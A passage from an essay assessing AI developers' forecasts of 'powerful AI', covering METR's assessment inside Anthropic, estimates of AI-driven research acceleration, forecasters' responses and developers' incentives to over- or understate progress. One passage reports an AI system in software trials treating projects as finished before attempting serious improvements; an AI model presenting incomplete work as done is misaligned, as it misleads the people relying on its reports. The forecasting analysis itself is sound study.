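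The conversion may be too generous to Anthropic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what AI could actually handle at OpenAI and 41 times what it could handle at Google. The estimates were extrapolated from general benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so the ratios may reflect the extrapolation as much as METR's tasks. Still, they are another reason to doubt that AI was secretly on the path.

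The path looks better for large programming projects whose results are easy to test. On that path, AI would usually complete projects such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language in another language by around October or November 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt estimated that by March AI already had a 50% chance of completing comparable tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, as long as they needed few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizons on such tasks to be about four times METR's, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. An AI system can write tests for this kind of software and keep fixing it until it passes, so early mistakes do little lasting damage. For these tasks, he concluded that each doubling of the time horizon was becoming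 easier than the last.

Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Neither of Greenblatt's paths included a date for proving a famous theorem, so we can't tell from the proof which was closer. But the proof shows that METR's figure badly understates what AI can do at its best on a checkable problem with expert guidance.

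Research acceleration, the speed-up in AI progress from having AI do part of the research, also looks closer to the path. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Greenblatt had thought this would require engineers to become ten times faster, more than the path allowed for September. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

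This acceleration is hard to reconcile with time horizons eight months behind the path. Perhaps AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to finish long tasks alone. Or AI may have contributed less than the acceleration suggests. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that extra computing power for experiments probably contributed too.

### How much of powerful AI already exists?

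Amodei's definition combines several abilities, and AI has made very uneven progress on them.

| Part of the definition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proving unsolved theorems | Met |
| Writing difficult software from scratch | Partly met: good on easily tested software, worse where judgement matters |
| Exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Unmet overall, though arguably met in parts of mathematics |
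| Doing anything a person can do remotely, better than the best people | Unmet: AI has most of the tools but not the skill |
| Working alone for hours, days or weeks, like a smart employee | Partly met: hours often, weeks only on some kinds of task |
| Running millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met: AI often works much faster than people, but outsiders can't check the number of copies |

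The theorem requirement is the easiest to grade. Under the definition, powerful AI only has to be able to prove unsolved theorems, so the proof qualifies even though Claude did not work alone. Alpöge describes guiding Claude's approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. An AI that needed no guidance would be closer to what most readers imagine.

Greenblatt's own software trials show why "partly" is fair. He spent an hour or two on instructions, then gave AI two projects that would take people three to 30 years. It completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The AI also tended to treat the work as finished before attempting the more serious improvements. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days' to slightly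 more than a week's progress, mainly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

METR found the same weakness in its latest tests. Models tried to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobel Prize winners' work consists largely of choosing which questions to pursue, so a system with superhuman technical skill but mediocre judgement may not surpass them. There is no agreed test for Amodei's other example, writing "extremely good novels".

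Current models also fail the "smart employee" part of the definition, which sounds like the least demanding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch AI set for an employee, including the two models that lead its index of general capabilities. The tasks come from one small organisation, and other employers may have lower standards. But an adequate employee would still fall short of Amodei's definition, which requires AI to do remote work better than the most capable people in the world.

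None of Greenblatt's three abilities has been achieved either. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR based this judgment on what it knew in September, before it finished its study inside Anthropic.

### What Greenblatt, Amodei and Clark have said since

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the early-2027 forecast was still the company's view. When Greenblatt wrote his essay two months later, he knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon, although he thought many employees expected it only somewhat later. An "official" forecast can apparently come from two senior people, so it may reflect less of the company's collective knowledge than the word "official" suggests.

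Amodei was less definite in early 2026. He told Patel that he was almost certain of reaching a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three years, which means early 2029 at the latest. This is compatible with the essay's "could come as early as 2026" but weaker than Anthropic's statement that "we expect" it by early 2027. A forecaster who anchored on Anthropic's date in March 2025 should have moved to a later date after that interview, even though AI was progressing faster than most people had expected.

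Anthropic has since made a more modest claim. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's share sale filing said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. But crossing it doesn't amount to powerful AI, because a company can double its rate of progress while people still choose the research directions and correct the AI's mistakes.

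Greenblatt moved towards Anthropic's view in the spring. He raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Several new models had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI complete far larger software projects than he had thought possible. But he still saw AI's poor judgement as a major obstacle, and thought judgement was improving more slowly than other abilities. His median estimate for when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 was early 2031.

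Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview mentioned a fourfold gain in productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that a true gain of that size would radically shorten his timelines, but that it was unclear what Anthropic meant. If employees had really achieved it in April, the company would have been ahead of the path, which had engineers not quite three times faster in June. Greenblatt's own estimate for early April was about 1.6 times, according to a machine-written summary on the news site PulseAugur. That was close to both the path's 1.8 for March and his own earlier prediction for December.

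Greenblatt's revenue forecast was also too low. He expected AI companies to reach about $100 billion in annualised revenue around May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed that level by July 2026. He was too cautious about several things, but so far he has been right that powerful AI would not arrive on Anthropic's schedule.

### Could it still come true?

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, METR's figure will reach about 110 hours by July 2027. Dividing that by two or three gives roughly 37 to 55 hours, or about one working week, for work inside a company. At that rate, AI would not reach the path's September 2026 level until the second half of 2028. So the forecast can come true only if progress speeds up sharply within months, or if AI can automate research without long time horizons on ordinary tasks.

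The AI Futures Project thinks progress probably will speed up. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most bullish forecaster had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a capability close to what Anthropic calls powerful AI.

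Tadepalli objects that faster AI research is weak evidence about AI's abilities in other fields. An AI system that improves AI may still lack the data to match experts in biology or engineering, and collecting that data could take a long time. This objection applies to Anthropic's forecast because its definition of powerful AI covers most disciplines. Even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, powerful AI could easily arrive a few months after "early 2027".

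The fairest deadline for Anthropic's forecast is the start of July 2027. Greenblatt takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year but allows the first six. For the forecast to count as correct, AI should by then have all three of the abilities he listed, not just the ability to do AI research. The forecast concerns what AI can do, so an unreleased system could meet it. Greenblatt expects strong public evidence to follow soon after, and judges could reasonably wait a few months for it.

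The forecast would clearly be wrong if AI companies still needed people to keep their research moving at a comparable pace, other than to answer occasional questions about priorities. Employees of those companies should be able to tell. A system that can automate AI research but not biology or most office work is harder to judge. It should count as a miss, because the definition requires Nobel-level ability across most disciplines, but the error would be much smaller than Greenblatt's 6% implied. A system that met the full definition in October 2027 would also miss the post's deadline, though it would fall within the submission's "late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic could not claim that as a success for "we expect", and the submission's "could" would have been just as true if no such system had arrived.

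## What do developers know and control that outsiders do not?

Greenblatt judged Anthropic's forecast by public trends, while Anthropic's own staff were already using models that nobody outside had tried. If private information like this makes developers' forecasts much better, a forecaster should give the developers' dates a lot of weight even when she can't check the reasoning behind them. Outsiders had little idea how much such information improved forecasts until November 2026, when METR published what its staff had learned from eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Several well-known forecasters changed their forecasts within days.

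### Four kinds of private information

Developers' most obvious advantage is access to unreleased models. AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The head start varies and is sometimes small. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones. The scores in each pair differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate.

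Developers can also estimate how strong a model will be before they finish it, partly from its "loss", which measures how badly it predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a developer who knows a lot about the pretrained model may still misjudge the finished one. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in results. Companies rarely share loss data, although OpenAI published its loss trend in November and Anthropic followed in December.

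Of the things developers know and outsiders do not, computing plans extend furthest into the future. Because Anthropic orders computing power a year or two ahead, it already knows roughly how much it will have in 2028. However, computing power is an input to research, and Anthropic can know how much it will have without knowing what the research will produce. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Someone who had known exactly how much training compute the company would use would therefore not have predicted the acceleration from that figure.

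Companies also measure how much AI helps their staff, but these measures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years earlier, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Employees' own estimates are much higher, at about 12-fold according to informal reports that Cotra cites. In May, METR (2026) noted that surveys tend to show larger gains than field experiments. The same month, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of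 risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

| Private information | What a developer can learn from it | Rough head start |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What the next public models will be able to do | A few weeks to 3 months |
| Training experiments | How strong the next pretrained model will be | 3 to 6 months |
| Computing plans | How much computing power will be available | 12 to 24 months |
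| Staff productivity | How fast research is moving now | None directly, perhaps 2 to 6 months through its effect on later models |

No developer publishes these head starts, so all except the one for computing plans are guesses from scattered evidence. If they are roughly right, private information helps most with forecasts for the next six months. OpenAI announced its goal of an automated AI researcher 29 months before the target date, probably further ahead than even its detailed computing plans extended.

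### What METR found inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the company's forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

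METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

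METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

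When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would have exaggerated the recent rise and led METR to overestimate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. In that case, the lower figure would be less relevant to Anthropic.

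METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its staff saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to.

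These findings cover "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade automatically, and may not apply to work that is harder to judge. Members of METR's team also disagreed among themselves, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and the company said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, but one researcher's favoured explanation appears in the published version only as "redacted non-AI factor".

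Publishing the redacted evidence would have let other researchers debate how to interpret it. That might not have settled the question, because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without it, the 80% figure is an informed guess, and outsiders cannot examine the reasons behind it.

Through its access, METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In a public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version. It gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration by a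 factor of 1.97.

The public wording was defensible, but readers might have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can therefore publish a true statement about its pace of progress that is much less informative than what it knows.

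### Could something other than AI explain it?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of that year, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed the change to AI research assistants, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

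The cause of the change would matter a great deal for forecasts. If it was reasoning training, Anthropic's rate of progress rose once and may stay at the new level. If it was AI research assistants, better models should speed up research further, and the rate should keep rising.

Some public data supports nostalgebraist's view. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits this view, since most of the other companies' acceleration would have come earlier. METR accepts that other factors contributed in late 2025 but thinks AI explains most of why progress is still fast. Its staff may have seen good evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, but Anthropic redacted their reasons.

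Anthropic's progress may have jumped once, with its Mythos model, and then continued at a moderately faster rate than before. METR's data rule out a jump with no later acceleration. But dprkay found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well, or 1.69 times if the jump comes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. dprkay guesses that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

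Company revenues have changed in a similar way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth accelerated largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of the total. A forecaster who saw only the total might have concluded that every company was speeding up.

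### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. Its researchers combined METR's two main estimates to get a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI in proportional terms gives almost the same figure, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues say the speed-up was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and they name METR's report as the biggest single reason they moved their forecast of superhuman AI researchers into 2027.

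Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of several inputs to that progress.

Cotra's argument starts with the two main sources of progress, better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total has doubled to four and training compute still adds one, better methods must now add three. Progress in methods is then three times as fast, although total progress is only twice as fast. If methods already contributed twice as much as training compute before the doubling, progress in methods is now 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of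 two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in a simple economic model called Cobb–Douglas:

rate of progress in methods ∝ √(researchers' work × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the rate of progress grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling the rate requires nine times as much work. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because researchers find the easiest improvements first, soKeeping up a faster pace takes more and more effort. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report.

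A tenfold gain means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, not as if each had become a team of ten. If better models then speed them up even more, each round of progress could come faster than the last. Cotra's extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year, but she calls it naive because it assumes that the acceleration will compound. Nobody has observed this over several generations of models, and a shortage of compute for experiments might prevent it.

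### How much of the change came from the data?

A model like Cotra's greatly amplifies METR's uncertainty. The table below applies the first two steps of her argument to different estimates of the overall speed-up, assuming AI caused all of it. The lower figure in each pair assumes that methods previously contributed twice as much as training compute, and the higher one assumes that the two contributed equally.

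| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Gain in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 3 times |
| 2 (METR's overall estimate) | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 times |

The highest overall speed-up in METR's range is a little over twice the lowest, but the highest gain in researchers' work is about twelve times the lowest. The result also depends on an assumption about experiment compute that Tadepalli doubts. If Anthropic now has twice as much experiment compute as it would have had on its old trend, tripling progress in methods would require only four and a half times as much work, instead of nine.

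The AI Futures Project published results from several methods, and their dates for superhuman AI researchers differ by more than a year. Comparing them makes it easier to separate the effect of the data from that of the model. The full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, predicts superhuman AI researchers in February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating the productivity gains reported by staff gives the middle of 2028.

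The February date deserves the least trust. It comes from the small share of simulations that had predicted such a rapid speed-up, and those may have been right for the wrong reasons. A forecaster should also suspect a model that gave less than 4% to something that then happened. If a rival model had given it 20%, the result would have been at least five times as likely under the rival. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had failed, but they describe the analysis as highly preliminary. The model gives a later date when they also assume that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May.

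The dates of late 2027 and mid-2028 are based on Anthropic's own figures on automation and productivity, without relying on METR's redacted evidence, yet they are earlier than the group's most bullish previous forecast. Much of the change could therefore have come from information that Anthropic had published. METR contributed partly by making those figures more believable, because its staff had examined the evidence behind them and still thought the acceleration was real.

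The measured speed-up also changed less than the forecasts did. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for its latest Haiku model had already put it at about 1.7, and adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. That is a small change for an estimate with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models mattered more because they made it difficult to dismiss the acceleration as a one-off jump with Mythos. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly and asked why others were so surprised, since people inside AI companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up.

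In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepted METR's findings but only partly agreed with the AI Futures Project. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra research work barely helps without faster growth in computing power. They can't be used to test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

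Davidson also points out that people who doubt AI's role in the acceleration still have to explain it. If progress doubled without much help from AI, either some other input grew unusually fast or research has become more productive than they thought. In the second case, a given amount of extra work from AI will achieve more in future. So the sceptical reading of METR's report is a weaker reason to expect slow progress than it first appears.

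These people all read the same redacted report, so their conclusions differ because of their earlier views and their models of AI research. METR's data gave everyone good reason to expect somewhat faster progress over the next year. Going from that to a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 depends mostly on assumptions about compounding.

### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

OpenAI has published internal data that need less interpretation. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, posted on 18 November 2026, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

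An outsider could not have collected these numbers, which make a short extrapolation possible. The odds of success rose from about 0.3 to 0.85 in seven months. If they rise by the same factor over the next seven, agents will complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027. People would still have to rescue or redo more than a quarter of these tasks, which take less than a working day. The 71% would also be an average over the tasks researchers choose to hand over, and those may become harder as agents improve.

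Costs might slow this down. OpenAI reported that the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the figure it had published for mid-August. According to dprkay, a researcher at the 90th percentile had reached $7,500 a day by then, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of the list price, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the spending becomes unsustainable. OpenAI knows and can plan around its true costs, which outsiders have to guess.

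### Are insiders really better informed?

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor concluded from the reversal on scaling in late 2024 that AI leaders knew little more than anyone else. They also thought academic researchers had as much expertise as the industry, so they saw no reason to defer to company leaders about the future of AI.

The argument about expertise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't address access to data. Greenblatt, Lifland and Cotra know as much about forecasting AI as almost anyone. Yet Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both badly underestimated how much AI would speed up progress this year, because they lacked measurements that expertise could not supply. Similarly, an accounting professor may understand a company's business as well as its finance chief does, but the professor doesn't have the chief's access to this month's sales figures.

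Inside information has probably also become more valuable since 2024. AI did very little AI research then, so outsiders could learn most of what mattered by testing public models. The rate of progress now depends partly on how well unreleased models do this research inside a few companies, and outsiders can see the results only after a delay, if at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for longer forecasts. Insiders are mostly only months ahead of outsiders, and forecasts for several years ahead depend on questions that neither group can answer from internal data, such as whether ideas will run out or whether judgement will improve as quickly as technical skill. CSET found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off, and it traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works. Anthropic's staff have to make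 such assumptions too. Private data should make their forecasts for the first year better than an outsider's, but much of that advantage will have gone by the third year.

Inside information improves a forecast only if the forecaster has seen and used it. A research leader may know exactly how the latest training run is going, while a chief executive in an interview may be relying on a summary and a general impression.

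### What developers control

Developers help determine AI progress by deciding how much to spend, which research to pursue and how to divide their computing power. When OpenAI set its goal of an automated AI researcher, it partly announced how it would use its own staff and chips. Hutton, Lee and Shu found a similar advantage among managers of ordinary companies, who forecast earnings better than analysts when the result depends on the managers' own decisions.

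Developers can also choose to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Outsiders could not have predicted when Anthropic would decide to slow down by extrapolating from benchmarks.

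The delay may barely change when powerful systems arrive. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic's staff can still look for better methods to use in January. Similarly, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

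Larger delays are possible, though. Pachocki has proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. If such limits caused OpenAI to miss its March 2028 goal, the miss would be weak evidence about whether its researchers had judged the technology correctly. Few statements about future capabilities mention this possibility, but the AI Futures Project says its forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who uses a developer's date should add the same condition and estimate separately how likely a slowdown is.

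A developer has little control over what happens outside the company. Customers decide whether to use its products, governments decide what is legal, and the economy affects how much money it can raise. This is one reason Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code came much closer to being true inside Anthropic, where managers can give every engineer the newest model, than across the world, where millions of programmers and their employers had to decide for themselves whether to use it.

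Unlike a company's sales forecast, a forecast of what AI will be able to do can come true without customers buying anything. A developer that predicts what its next model will do in three months may already have a version to test, and it decides when to release the model. Such forecasts should be at least as informative as NVIDIA's sales forecast for the next quarter.

For dates two or three years away, a developer has less basis for its forecast than a manufacturer has for next year's sales plan. The manufacturer usually knows how to make the product and already has some of the orders. A developer aiming for a fully automated researcher has to discover methods that may not exist yet, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them. A developer can also reach a benchmark target by training its models on tasks that resemble the benchmark, whereas accounting rules make it much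 harder for a manufacturer to reach a revenue target without selling more.

A developer's control over its own work is also less useful for forecasting the whole industry. If the question is when any company will have an automated AI researcher, the first company to succeed sets the date. Anthropic's plans then matter only if no rival gets there first, and a delay at Anthropic may not change the date. A forecaster who knows one developer's goal has information about only that company, and the developer can't see its rivals' internal results either.

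## What does a developer gain or lose by a wrong forecast?

A developer can know a lot about its next model and still publish a misleading forecast, because the people who write forecasts care how investors, governments and rivals will react. Managers of ordinary companies also care about reactions, and Rogers and Stocken found that they seem to bias their forecasts most when investors can't easily detect it. AI developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate future capabilities, and outsiders may need years to find out which way a forecast was biased.

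### Reasons to predict fast progress

The most obvious reason for a developer to forecast powerful AI soon is money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, but its computing commitments are several times that. The rest has to come from customers and investors, and an investor who expects powerful AI in two years will pay more for shares than one who expects it in fifteen. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks OpenAI has few places besides the stock market to find the capital it needs.

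Forecasting early dates also helps a developer recruit, since a researcher with several offers may prefer the company that expects to build the most important technology soon, especially if it pays partly in shares. The effect on sales is less clear. A customer choosing a supplier for five years will want the one that expects to be ahead, but a customer who expects a much better model in six months might wait for it.

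Developers may also want governments to act. Anthropic published its forecast of powerful AI alongside policy advice to the White House, and such advice sounds more urgent if the technology is two years away than twenty. But someone who really expected powerful AI by early 2027 would have given the same advice, so this doesn't show that the forecast was insincere.

### Reasons to predict slow progress

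A developer that wants to avoid regulation or public alarm has a motive to understate future capabilities. Lawmakers who believe that AI will soon do most office work are more likely to restrict it than lawmakers who expect a slightly better chatbot. A detailed forecast can also help rivals by showing them which methods are working. Some developers have promised to take expensive safety measures once their models reach a certain capability level, which gives them a reason to overlook evidence that the models have reached it.

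METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the company's acceleration, which is the best evidence that developers sometimes understate in practice. The finding isn't evidence of bad faith, since Anthropic may have been protecting trade secrets or may have been unsure.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's share prospectus plays down the danger of AI so that the company sounds as normal as possible. But he also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor could therefore find the prospectus both too calm about the risks and too excited about the technology. A forecaster will learn more by asking who a document was written for and what the developer wanted from those readers than by assuming that everything a developer publishes is hype.

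### Who joins an AI company?

A developer's forecasts could be biased even if all its staff are honest, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company and stay.

In an invented example, a large group of researchers estimate when AI will be able to replace them. Their dates follow a bell curve with an average of 2034 and a standard deviation of four years. If only the quarter with the earliest dates go to work for AI companies, the average date inside those companies will be about 2029, five years earlier than the whole group's, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. Asking more employees won't correct this, because they were all selected in the same way.

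The filter is probably stronger for leaders. Starting an AI company in the 2010s made much more sense to people who expected the technology to improve quickly, and those who were proved right now run very large companies. They have good reason to trust their instincts, but their success comes partly from one well-timed bet.

Selection doesn't always make a group less accurate. If the right answer in the example is 2030, the employees' forecast is only one year too early, while the whole group's is four years too late. The record since early 2025 looks more like this case. Employees also disagree with each other. Anthropic's official date seems to have come from two of its leaders, so it may reflect how they were selected more than how the staff were.

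### Do chief executives' dates deserve any weight?

Benjamin Todd's 2025 article on how soon AI might match human abilities opens with forecasts from Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In an online discussion, one reader called this a weak start. The reader argued that chief executives who compete for investment almost have to predict rapid progress, and that nobody takes tobacco executives' word on whether tobacco is safe.

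Another reader suspected that the dates would keep slipping. Musk had predicted fully self-driving cars within about a year nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. In 2023 Amodei had said that AI resembling "a generally well educated human" could be two or three years away, and about 18 months later he still seemed to put something similar two or three years away. Todd replied that the earlier forecast was about AI that could pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation, while the later one was about AI that could do original scientific work.

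Todd's main defence was that he had asked about capability, not harm. If you want to know how fast cars will be in five years, he said, it is reasonable to ask the car industry. He wouldn't ignore company leaders or defer to them completely, and he said his argument didn't depend on their forecasts. His critic answered that carmakers also have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning subsidies. The critic would rather ask workers and technicians off the record, but made an exception for chief executives who keep saying things that hurt their own companies.

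On forecasts for the next year or so, the evidence so far supports Todd, since company leaders' dates were closer than most experts' were. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because tobacco companies had every reason to call their products safe and almost none to call them dangerous, whereas AI developers have reasons to do both. Talking to staff off the record is a good idea because it removes the motive to impress an audience, but it doesn't correct for selection. The exception for damaging statements is hard to apply, because a claim that AI will soon speed up its own development may worry regulators and please investors.

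A reader also noted that Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027 and OpenAI roughly $100–120 billion in 2029, when Microsoft was already making about $250 billion a year. The reader asked why these forecasts were so low if the companies really expected AI to match people by then. Todd answered that revenue lags behind capability, and that OpenAI probably thought investors wouldn't believe higher figures. The reader asked whether that meant OpenAI was telling the truth when it predicted rapid progress and lying otherwise.

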